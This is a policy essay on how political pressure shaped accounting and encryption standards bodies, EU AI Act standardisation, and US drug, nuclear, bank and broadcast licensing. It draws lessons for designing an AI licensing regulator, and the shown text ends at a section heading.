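Some bodies that write technical rules have no members appointed by a president. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private organisation, writes the rules US companies follow when reporting profits. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) does the same for companies in more than a hundred countries. Both boards have changed their plans or rules under pressure from politicians, and the IASB did so in about a week. Making an AI regulator private or international therefore does not guarantee that it will be free of political pressure.

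### How a standard gets made and why it moves money

At most standards bodies, a committee of experts writes a draft, the public comments on it, and the experts revise it before a vote. The standard then depends on others for its force. Firms may adopt it because their customers expect it, or a government may treat compliance with it as compliance with the law.

| Body | Status | Who gives its standards force |
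|---|---|---|
| FASB | Private, US | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which recognises them as the rules for listed companies |
| IASB | Private, international | Governments that adopt them, including the EU, which approves each change separately |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | US government agency | Federal agencies, and the companies that sell to them |
| CEN and CENELEC | Private, European | The European Commission, which cites approved standards in the EU's Official Journal |

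Accounting standards can change how investors and supervisors treat a company. They look apolitical partly because they don't change how much cash it has. A company might earn $100 million and give its staff $30 million worth of stock options, which are rights to buy its shares later at a fixed price. It would report a profit of $100 million if it could ignore the options and $70 million if it had to "expense" them, or count them as a cost.

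Accounting rules can determine whether supervisors intervene in a bank. A bank might have $50 million of capital, meaning its assets minus its debts, and hold bonds whose market price has fallen from $100 million to $60 million. Fair-value accounting, which records assets at the price they would fetch in an orderly sale, might leave it with $10 million of capital. If the bank can argue that recent sales were distressed and value the bonds at $85 million, it keeps $35 million.

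David Dreier, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored a bill on stock options, said, "This is a public policy issue. This is not an accounting issue." *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?* (Bischof, Daske and Sextroh, 2018) quotes him and identifies 154 members of the House of Representatives who co-sponsored bills on stock options in 2003–04, and 139 who commented publicly on fair value in 2008–09. The paper uses campaign donations to measure members' ties to the affected firms, and past votes to measure their ideology.

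Ideology helped explain which politicians took part in debates about bank bail-outs or executive pay, but ties to industry mattered most once the debate turned to accounting details. Technical language therefore seems to have discouraged politicians with principles at stake more than those with donors at stake, which is a problem for anyone who hopes it will keep politics out. However, the study measures who took part, not how far they changed the rules.

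### Stock options in 1994 and 2004

In the early 1990s FASB proposed that companies expense the stock options they gave employees. Technology firms, which relied on options to pay their staff, objected vehemently, and the six largest accounting firms sent a joint letter of concern. On 3 May 1994 the Senate adopted *Amendment No. 1668* (Lieberman 1994), sponsored by senators from both parties, which urged the board to leave the existing treatment alone. The same day, it voted 94 to 2 for another amendment, on "the protection of accounting principles" (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 97*). FASB's chairman wrote to that amendment's sponsor, Carl Levin, that the board was "especially heartened" by the vote (Beresford 1994).

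In June, Beresford told two of the senators who opposed the plan that the board would not make a final decision until early 1995. In December 1994 the board dropped the requirement, and its members acknowledged that they had yielded to political pressure, as the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1994) reported. Companies would have to disclose the cost of options but would not have to deduct it from their profits. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had supported the plan but advised the board not to risk its own future, according to the SEC Historical Society.

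The finance magazine CFO later wrote that the retreat had let FASB "live to fight another day", but that board members and others involved had come to regret it. Nobody can know whether the board would have survived if it had held out. Proposals to make the SEC reject the plan had failed, so the board may have given way to a threat Congress would never have carried out. Investors meanwhile continued to receive flattering profit figures. According to CFO, Jeffrey Skilling, former chief executive of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, told senators in 2002 that the intervention had allowed companies like Enron to inflate their reported profits.

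After Enron, FASB again tried to require companies to expense stock options, and opponents sought to stop it through Congress. A 2003 House bill, which did not pass, would have made the SEC study the effects for three years and barred it from recognising a new rule in the meantime. In July 2004 the House voted 312 to 111 to limit expensing to options granted to a company's five highest-paid executives until a study was complete. Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004) reported that the Senate was unlikely to take up the bill, partly because Richard Shelby, who chaired its banking committee, opposed it. Shelby had co-sponsored the amendment against FASB ten years earlier. Accounting Today's *Accounting Rulemakers Get Support from Senate* (2004) reported that two Democratic and two Republican senators also introduced a resolution supporting FASB. FASB issued the rule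 in December 2004.

FASB was a private body in both 1994 and 2004, so being private cannot explain why it lost the first time and won the second. It won in 2004 because the Senate did not follow the House. Enron had probably made it politically riskier for senators to attack an accounting rule, but one hostile committee chairman might still have changed the result.

### Fair value during the financial crisis

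The IASB had less time to resist political pressure. In the autumn of 2008, EU leaders complained that European banks were at a disadvantage to competitors that reported under US rules. On 7 October, EU finance ministers called for equal treatment. The trustees who oversee the IASB let it suspend its normal procedure, and on 13 October it allowed banks to move certain assets out of categories carried at fair value. The board published no draft for comment and finished the work in about a week, according to a summary by the accounting firm KPMG in The Philippine Star (2008).

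The European review was just as quick. EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on accounting standards, approved the amendment the next day without consulting the public, as EFRAG's *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments* explains. Member states voted unanimously for it on 15 October, according to IAS Plus' *EC Declaration on IAS 39 and IFRS 7* (2008). The amendment applied retroactively from 1 July, as the ministers had requested, so that banks could use it for the quarter that had just ended, according to a Commission statement carried by Mondo Visione (2008).

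There was a respectable argument for the change, since it brought the international rules closer to the American ones. But the board skipped consultation and backdated the change, which it would hardly have needed to do if it had simply reconsidered the accounting. *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39*, a study by the audit firm Mazars, found that eleven of the twelve European banks it examined had used the new option, and that they avoided €13.5 billion in losses.

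The pressure continued after the IASB gave way. Before the end of October, the Commission asked for three further changes or clarifications in time for the banks' annual reports, according to IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008). Compliance Week's *IASB's relaxed fair value rules relieve EU banks* reported that the IASB said it still wanted fair value for all financial assets in the long term.

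The US bank rescue law of October 2008 provided a way around FASB by giving the SEC the option to suspend fair-value accounting. The SEC left fair-value accounting in place and concluded in a study that it had not played a meaningful part in the crisis. Congress then turned back to FASB with a message that Bischof and colleagues record as "If you do not act, we will." At a hearing on 12 March 2009, a questioner asked FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, whether the board could finish new guidance by 2 April.

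The board released its proposals on 17 March, allowed 15 days for comment and scheduled a meeting for the day after comments closed, according to the Financial Executives blog (2009). It met the deadline, voting on 2 April to relax the rules. One change, on how companies report lasting falls in the value of their investments, passed by only three votes to two, the Journal of Accountancy reported.

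FASB gave the banks less in the final text than in the draft. It had proposed that companies presume every sale in an inactive market was distressed unless they had proof otherwise, which would have made it easier to disregard low prices. The board dropped this presumption, according to IAS Plus (2009). Accounting Today's *FASB explains fair value changes* reported that the board also insisted the aim was still to reflect what an asset would fetch in an orderly sale. Even a short consultation may therefore have limited the concession, although the published changes do not show which comments, if any, persuaded the board.

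The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and other investor advocates said that political pressure had damaged FASB's independence. The foundation that oversees FASB replied that the board had kept to its minimum period for public comment, according to the Financial Executives blog. Both can be true, because the minimum was short enough for the board to follow its procedure and still meet a politician's deadline. Unlike the ITC, FASB set its own timetable, so Congress could press it to hurry.

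Because FASB and the IASB were private, no senator could dismiss a FASB member for supporting the expensing of options, and no finance minister could order the IASB to vote. But both boards depended on governments to give their standards force, and governments could achieve much of the same effect by threatening to withhold it. The IASB's international status may even have made it more vulnerable, since it needed the continued support of the EU, one of its largest users, and European governments could complain about any difference from US rules.

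### How a flawed encryption standard survived

NIST, a government agency, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. NIST's best-known failure came from its dependence on another part of government. In 2006 it published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for producing the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. In 2007 the researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose certain constants in the method could have built in a back door, a secret way to predict its output.

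NIST kept the method. Between July 2008 and March 2014 it issued 73 certificates for products that used it, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2014), a critic's account. In September 2013 news reports indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and advises on security, had planted a back door in the method. NIST then told the public to stop using it, and removed it from its standard in April 2014. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported that about 70 vendors were still using the method when the story broke.

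The NSA's influence on NIST created an institutional problem similar to the one political pressure creates. It was not political pressure in the usual sense, because the NSA is an intelligence agency and nobody has shown that an elected official asked NIST to keep the flaw. NIST's task was to make encryption secure, but the law required it to consult the NSA, which also had an interest in breaking encryption. NIST lacked a reliable way to tell good advice from bad.

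NIST asked its advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate, and the committee brought in a panel of outside experts. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (July 2014), the committee's report, includes the panel's findings. The experts identified "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" that had let the method into the standard even though NIST knew of outside concerns, as NIST acknowledged. The committee accepted that NIST might still seek the NSA's advice, but said NIST "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted" (quoted in Laurie, *VCAT report on NIST's process review*, 2014). NIST could do this with its own staff or with help from outside cryptographers.

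The reforms were mostly procedural. NIST had already published a draft account in February 2014 of how it develops cryptographic standards, according to a timeline by Kelsey (2015), a member of its staff. It sought public comments and reported on its response to the committee a year later, in NIST (2015). An AI licensing body would need similar expertise of its own, since developers and intelligence agencies would know more than most officials about what a model can do, and both could have reasons to give biased advice.

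Defenders of standards bodies can fairly reply that open procedure helped expose these failures and sometimes reverse them. NIST published the method in full, so outsiders could find the weakness within about a year. FASB's comment periods and the Senate's recorded votes showed who had pressed the board and when, which helped supporters of expensing make their case again. The IASB's critics had no such chance in October 2008 because they had no draft to criticise before the board acted.

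Openness worked slowly, however. NIST acted on Dual_EC_DRBG only after the news reports, six years after the researchers' warning, and FASB took ten years to bring back its rule on stock options. An accounting board can still correct the next year's accounts, but nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, after a regulator wrongly lets a developer publish them.

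### Who prevails in international standard setting

Politics also enters standard setting without a crisis or an open threat. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli studied the IASB and two bodies that set product standards, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), they describe private rulemaking as "a highly institutionalized political process" in which people argue in technical language.

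They found that countries do best when their domestic institutions fit the international ones. A good fit gives a country's firms early information about a proposal and a single, effective voice while the draft is still easy to change. Firms that arrive late have to reopen a text others have already agreed on, which is harder even with a large market share or a sound technical argument.

The advantage therefore varies with the subject. Europeans have it in product standards because each country usually has one national body that gathers views and takes them to ISO or the IEC. The US has many competing standards organisations, so American firms tend to learn of proposals later and present their views less clearly. In accounting, the US has the advantage because FASB is a single, experienced body that resembles the IASB, while European accounting traditions have been more divided. Much of the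 evidence comes from business surveys, which record how firms see their own influence and may miss pressure that the firms didn't notice.

This theory would explain why European governments bypassed the IASB in 2008. They had less influence over its ordinary drafting than their importance as users of its standards might suggest, and the crisis gave them a faster way to get changes.

### Europe's AI standards

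The EU's AI Act relies on standards bodies to turn broad legal duties into detailed requirements. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, does much of this work. The Act's "high-risk" rules cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education and policing. A standard counts as harmonised once the European Commission has requested it, reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

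The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the law's requirements but cannot interfere with technical content that does. The Commission has already found that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not satisfy the AI Act's rule on quality management because the standard's concept of "risk" differs too much from the Act's.

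Drafters of EU standards for AI have to make value judgments as well as technical ones. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out that they must make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights. For instance, a committee that decides how accurate a hiring system must be for different groups of applicants is also deciding how much unfairness employers may tolerate.

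In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, and it later extended the deadline to August 2025. They missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which has since been updated. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures the two bodies adopted in October 2025 to finish by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete the six most delayed drafts. If a draft won enough support in the public enquiry, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version.

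Skipping the vote saves time, but the first version might not be changed to address a valid objection. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The standards bodies have at least kept the public enquiry, which the IASB skipped in 2008.

By early December 2026, the Commission had cited one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). The others were still in development as of October. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It instead pointed their developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption of compliance.

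The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, lists the late standards among its reasons for easing compliance. It moved the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI, such as toys and medical devices, now have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

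The Commission wanted the rules to start after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were ready, subject to final deadlines. Parliament and the member states rejected this and chose fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Fixed dates give a slow committee, or a company that benefits from delay, less control over when the law applies. Legislators can still change the dates by amending the law again.

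Political pressure may have influenced the postponement, but it probably did not cause all of the drafting delay. The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the size and diversity of the committee, and requirements that existing international standards did not cover. CEN and CENELEC had also missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules. But according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, technology companies had lobbied for looser rules and the US government had raised concerns. The Commission denied that it was backing down. The late standards gave it a good technical reason to postpone, though it may have had other reasons too.

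Outsiders cannot easily tell who influenced the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that the committee's minutes and its experts' affiliations were secret. The Commission replied that its own records did not include the affiliations. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That total is weak evidence about industry's influence, because "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients. The complaint had asked for consultants to name their clients.

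The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully, but suggested ways it could encourage the bodies that write them to be more open. Until those bodies publish minutes and affiliations, the public will see the drafts that reach the enquiry stage but not who argued for a weaker requirement or a later date.

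## How politics affects drug, nuclear, bank and broadcast licensing

Unlike a standards committee, which writes rules for a whole industry, a licensing body decides whether one company may sell, build or broadcast, so a politician who wants to help or punish that company knows whom to press and when. US politicians have pressed drug, nuclear, bank and broadcast regulators in this way, with mixed success. The strongest protection came from a rule based on how long ago volunteers had received a vaccine, a fact that was hard to dispute. Expert staff alone offered less protection, and a numerical rule for closing banks made no measurable difference.

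| Body | What it permits | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Sale of a medicine | Substantial evidence that it works, and enough information to show it is safe; a looser test in emergencies |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Building and running a reactor | "Adequate protection" of public health and safety |
| State and federal bank regulators | Operating a bank | Whether the bank is solvent and sound; since 1991, also a minimum level of capital |
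| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Use of a broadcast frequency | The "public interest, convenience, and necessity" |

### Two emergency decisions at the FDA

In a public health emergency, the FDA can authorise a medicine without the evidence that drug law normally requires. The agency only has to find it reasonable to believe that the product may work and that the likely benefits outweigh the risks. In 2020, under the same president and commissioner, the FDA applied this test to a malaria drug and to vaccines, and it gave in to pressure far more readily over the drug.

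In March 2020 President Trump promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. On 28 March the FDA authorised it for some hospital patients, based on laboratory results and small, weak studies. Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that develops and buys emergency medicines, later said in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had pressed for wide access. The FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, after larger studies found no benefit, although Trump still defended the drug. Political pressure seems to have influenced the FDA only while the evidence was weak. But the FDA might have authorised the drug anyway, because hospitals had no proven treatment and many were already using it.

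That autumn the FDA wanted vaccine makers to follow their volunteers for longer before applying, with "a median follow-up duration of at least two months" after the last dose, according to CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election*. This meant at least half the volunteers had to be two months past their final dose. To apply by election day, 3 November, a company would have needed to give half its volunteers that dose by 3 September.

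On 5 October, The New York Times reported that White House officials had blocked the FDA's COVID-19 vaccine guidance, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (2020). The next day the FDA included the standard in briefing papers for its outside vaccine advisers, who were due to meet on 22 October. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who ran a consumer group, pointed out in *FDA releases COVID-19 vaccine guidelines despite White House opposition* that the agency had in effect published the guidelines by making public its advice to individual companies. The White House then cleared the formal guidance, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block* (2020). Trump called the guidance "just another political hit job", according to AFP's *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine*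 (2020).

The companies already knew the standard, so the block could not have kept it from them. Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccines, had said a week earlier that they knew it, and HealthDay's *White House approves tougher rules for COVID-19 vaccine development* (2020) reported that publication was meant to reassure the public. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, said he knew nobody in the industry who objected, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines, FDA releases* (2020). Roll Call noted that the guidance did not bind the FDA, so officials could legally have authorised a vaccine with less data. But they would then have been publicly abandoning their own standard a few weeks before an election.

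The rule may not have delayed any vaccine past the election. Fierce Pharma reported that only Pfizer had a chance of applying in time. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November, six days after the vote, so it might have missed the date even without the rule. The episode is therefore better evidence that the FDA could defend a standard than that the standard changed the outcome.

### Overruling the experts

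Congress gives the power to approve drugs to the secretary of health and human services, who delegates it to the FDA. In December 2011 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, concluded that girls of any age could safely buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. The secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled her and kept the prescription requirement for girls under 17. No health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA before. President Obama, who faced re-election in 11 months, said he had not taken part in the decision but supported it.

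Sebelius justified her decision on technical grounds, saying the manufacturer had too little data on the youngest girls who might use the drug. Drug law tells officials to refuse an application when important data are missing. But in April 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, called the decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the FDA to lift the age limits on emergency contraceptives. The FDA lifted them for Plan B One-Step in June, 18 months after Sebelius's decision and seven months after the election. The delay is consistent with the theory of a political cycle, but one case is not enough to establish it.

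Sebelius could overrule Hamburg without dismissing her or changing the law, because the secretary held the legal authority. A longer fixed term for the commissioner would not have prevented this. An AI licensing law would have the same weakness if it gave licensing power to a cabinet secretary and left the secretary to delegate it to scientists.

### Reputation and its limits

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency's strength comes largely from its reputation. Doctors, scientists, drug companies, patients and members of Congress all watch the agency, and they value different things, such as technical skill, fair procedure or concern for patients. An agency with a good reputation among several of these groups has allies that a president would be reluctant to offend.

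The vaccine dispute fits this account well. Companies needed the FDA's good reputation to win public trust in their vaccines. In September 2020 nine of them had promised to seek approval only after large trials showed that their products were safe and effective. When Trump pressed the FDA to weaken its rule, the agency therefore had an advantage that few regulators have, because the companies it regulated were content to follow the rule.

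Concern for its reputation can also make an agency too slow to approve drugs, because patients harmed by an approved drug are usually easier to identify than patients who die waiting for one. That concern did not stop the authorisation of hydroxychloroquine. An agency's reputation also depends on its staff, whom politicians can replace.

The second Trump administration changed who applies the legal test for vaccines at the FDA without changing the test. In March 2025, health officials told Peter Marks, the agency's top vaccine regulator, to resign or be fired. Marks wrote in his resignation letter that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, did not want "truth and transparency" about vaccines.

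In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for a flu vaccine based on mRNA, the technology in its COVID-19 vaccine. The agency said the trial was not "adequate and well-controlled", a phrase from drug law, because Moderna had compared its product with a standard flu vaccine rather than the best one available for older people. Moderna replied that the FDA had earlier accepted this design, and about a week later the agency agreed to review the application. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. is a prominent critic of mRNA vaccines, but that does not prove he influenced the refusal. Still, officials were able to refuse the application and then accept it even though the legal phrase was well established.

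The FDA has also begun to reward companies with faster reviews. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for products that serve "national priorities", promising a decision in one to two months instead of about ten to twelve. The criteria include making medicines in the United States, which has no bearing on whether a drug works. Officials can therefore favour a company for reasons outside the mandate without formally lowering the standard of evidence.

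### Deadlines at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members serve fixed five-year terms, and Congress left them to decide what "adequate protection" requires. Over about three weeks in May and June 2025, President Trump put pressure on the commission's timetable, methods, staff and membership.

On 23 May Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on extending the life of an existing one within a year. The deadlines pause only if the applicant fails to do its part. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so the order enforces the deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can recover. If a cap covers 10,000 hours of work and an unfamiliar design needs 12,000, the NRC must either pay for the last 2,000 hours from other funds or cut them from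 the review.

There is a good case for deadlines. According to the order, only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and indefinite delay can stop a project as surely as a refusal. Deadlines can also protect a decision from politics, as they seem to do at the ITC, where presidents cannot choose when a case ends.

But officials may still have unresolved doubts when the deadline arrives. A short deadline hurts the applicant if officials must then refuse, and it hurts safety if they feel obliged to approve. The order does not require approval, but it states the president's policy of lowering regulatory barriers and quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. Officials who refuse an application because they ran out of time would be defying that policy.

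Congress has linked the FDA's funding to drug review deadlines since 1992. In a 2008 study, Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to later need serious safety warnings or leave the market. FDA staff used the agency's own records to dispute the finding. If the finding is right, a deadline can make decisions worse even when nobody applies pressure in a particular case.

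Trump also intervened in how the NRC assesses radiation risk. The commission assumes that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. In his order, he declared that this model lacks a sound scientific basis and told the NRC to reconsider it. Scientists disagree about the effects of very low doses, but by rejecting the model when he ordered the review, Trump made it harder for the commission to conclude that the model was right.

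Some of this was a request for the NRC to follow its mandate, since the order quotes a 2024 law in which Congress told the agency to license efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Trump's later dismissal of a commissioner is harder to defend on those grounds. Morgan Lewis' *Leadership at the NRC* (2025) reported that he removed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term ran until 2029, in a White House email on 13 June. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reported that no president had fired a commissioner since the agency was created in 1975.

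Hanson said that Trump had fired him "without cause" and contrary to law (Los Angeles Times, *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety*, 2025). A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (Siegel and Tamborrino, *President Trump Fires Democrat Nuclear Safety Commissioner*, 2025). She was describing a disagreement over policy, not neglect of duty. The American Nuclear Society (2025), most of whose members stand to gain from more reactors, warned that arbitrary removals could delay the expansion of nuclear power by making regulation less certain.

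Licensing has since become faster. NRC staff finished the safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after about 18 months and well ahead of the original schedule, and the commission approved construction in March 2026. That review began a year before the executive order, so the order cannot fully explain its speed. In October 2026 the NRC decided to let applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

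The NRC also set time limits for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. Most will have to finish within 18, 12 or six months, depending on how complex the case is. A hearing can start before NRC staff complete their technical review (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026). This saves time, but opponents may have to argue about a safety problem before they can read the staff's full analysis.

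The NRC softened both rules after public comments. Critics of the data rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that classified military data could escape civilian scrutiny, and the NRC added a clause confirming that its safety standards still applied. In the hearings rule, the NRC dropped a plan to make opponents argue the merits of an objection before it had agreed to hear them, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC proposed its main 553-page licensing overhaul by early July 2026, more than four months after the deadline for proposals in the president's order, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

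The NRC's loss of staff could matter more than any single rule. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", FedScoop reported, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. Inexperienced staff with a fixed deadline are likely to rely more on what the applicant tells them. This doesn't show that the NRC has licensed an unsafe reactor, but serious accidents are so rare that many years could pass before anyone knew if it had.

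### Bank failures and election dates

Research on bank closures comes closer than individual cases to showing how often politics changes a decision, because many banks fail and elections fall on known dates. Closing a bank hurts its owners, employees, borrowers and some depositors immediately, while the cost of waiting falls later, on taxpayers or an insurance fund. A politician facing an election therefore has a reason to want the closure delayed.

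Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied 164 large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s. Forty of them failed within seven years. A government was about 70 per cent less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence in the year before an election than at other times. The result held after Brown and Dinç allowed for the economy and each bank's condition.

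Forty failures are not many, and other explanations are possible. Governments often spend more before elections, which might prevent weak banks from failing without any interference in regulation. In some countries, they can also call an election early, while the economy is doing well. They may also avoid closing banks for reasons unrelated to voters. In *Too Many to Fail?* (2011), Brown and Dinc found that governments were less likely to close a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak, perhaps because they feared a panic.

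The United States provides a cleaner test because the law fixes election dates and states elect governors in different years. In *Elections, political competition and bank failure*, Liu and Ngo (2014) followed 22,230 commercial banks from 1976 to 2010, of which 1,966 failed. State-licensed banks were about 45 per cent less likely to fail in the year before a governor's election. Estimates from other statistical methods ranged from about 20 to 65 per cent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

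The whole effect came from states where the governor's party controlled both houses of the legislature. Liu and Ngo suggest that a strong opposition makes interference harder to arrange or easier to expose. They found no clear evidence that close elections produced more delay. In normal years, banks were also more likely to receive government help that kept them open in the year before an election (82 rescues) than in the year after (47).

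The effect does not appear in a simple count of failures. Between 1934 and 2012, 941 banks and savings institutions failed in the year before an election for governor and 963 in the year after. Liu and Ngo argue that two financial crises hid the pattern because they happened to concentrate failures before elections. Without the crisis years, 236 failed in the year before and 386 in the year after. The correction is reasonable, but the result depends on adjusting properly for the crises.

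Liu and Ngo also looked at federally licensed banks, which state regulators cannot close. The fall in failures before elections was not statistically significant for these banks, and Liu and Ngo treat this as support for their explanation. But the estimated fall was about 38 per cent, by a rough calculation from their main model. This is close to the figure for state banks, so the test may have been too imprecise to detect a real fall. If federal banks also fail less often before state elections, pressure on state regulators cannot fully explain the pattern. The local economy may play a part, or state and local politicians may lobby federal regulators too.

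The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) tried to seize AmTrust, a Cleveland savings bank, in January 2009. According to Liu and Ngo, an Ohio congressman and Cleveland's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure. The FDIC took over the bank that December, and the failure cost its insurance fund $2 billion, though some of that loss would have occurred even without the delay.

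Congress passed a law in 1991 to prevent such delays, because regulators had let insolvent savings institutions keep operating in the 1980s. The law requires penalties that grow as a bank's capital falls, and the FDIC must put a bank into receivership when its capital drops below 2 per cent of assets. Liu and Ngo compared the years before and after the law and found no significant change in the election effect. They conclude that such rules cannot work without politicians' support.

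### What "the public interest" allows

Broadcast law gives officials the most freedom of the four. According to ABC's *Opposition to Petitions to Deny Renewals of Licenses* (2026), the FCC should renew a licence if the station has served the public interest and has committed no serious violations or pattern of abuse. The same law gives the FCC no power to censor. But neither Congress nor the FCC has ever defined the public interest, so decisions depend heavily on who is in charge.

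Two FCC chairmen appointed by Trump have read the law in opposite ways. When Trump said in 2017 that networks should lose their licences for biased news, Ajit Pai replied that the FCC had no authority to revoke a licence over "the content of a particular newscast". In July 2026 Trump made the same demand after ABC and NBC declined to show one of his speeches live. Brendan Carr, by then the chairman, said the decision would count in the FCC's review of ABC's licences, according to *Brendan Carr Says ABC's Refusal To Air a Trump Speech Could Affect* (2026), a Reason opinion piece critical of Carr.

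The FCC must also approve licence transfers when a broadcaster is sold. In July 2025 it approved the sale of Paramount, which owns CBS, to Skydance. Skydance had promised to have no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias. Three weeks before the approval, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump over a CBS interview. Carr said the lawsuit had nothing to do with the FCC's review. Whether or not that is true, a company that needs approval under such an open-ended test has a reason to please the president.

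The FCC's review of ABC began on 28 April 2026, when an official ordered eight ABC-owned stations to apply for licence renewal within 30 days. Bloomberg Government's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026) reported that Trump had told ABC the day before to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over a joke. The licences were due to expire between 2028 and 2031. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the FCC had not called for an early renewal in more than fifty years. ABC acknowledges one exception, a similar order to another broadcaster the day before its own.

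The FCC (2026) said in the order that it was investigating possible unlawful discrimination, which Carr has linked to ABC's diversity programmes. Enforcing discrimination law is a legitimate task, and the FCC had opened the investigation the year before. But the FCC also said that an early renewal would let it check whether ABC was meeting its public interest obligations "more broadly", which allowed the inquiry to cover almost anything the network did.

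ABC also points out that the FCC cannot by law grant a renewal more than 30 days before a licence expires, so the stations would have had to wait years for approval, however good their applications. In the meantime they would have had to run news and comedy programmes with their licences in doubt. The FCC's pressure could therefore work without the agency refusing a renewal, and Carr could truthfully say, as he did in Winslow's *Carr Calls ABC Suit `Meritless'*, that the agency had "made no decision".

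On 25 November 2026 federal judge Loren AliKhan stopped the review until ABC's lawsuit is decided. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation for its speech, and counted at least 11 times that Trump had publicly urged the FCC to take away its licences, according to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*. She also found that the threat had already influenced programmes. ABC had streamed Trump's July speech online and put Kimmel's interview with a political candidate on YouTube instead of television, as Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses* reports.

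The ruling is preliminary, and the FCC says it is wrong on the facts and the law. It also leaves most of the FCC's power intact, since AliKhan refused to forbid other threats and the agency can continue its discrimination investigation. ABC won a partial victory because the Constitution protects speech. A reactor builder who suspected political retaliation would usually have to rely on other arguments, such as that the agency lacked evidence for its decision.

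### Whether a number protects better than expertise

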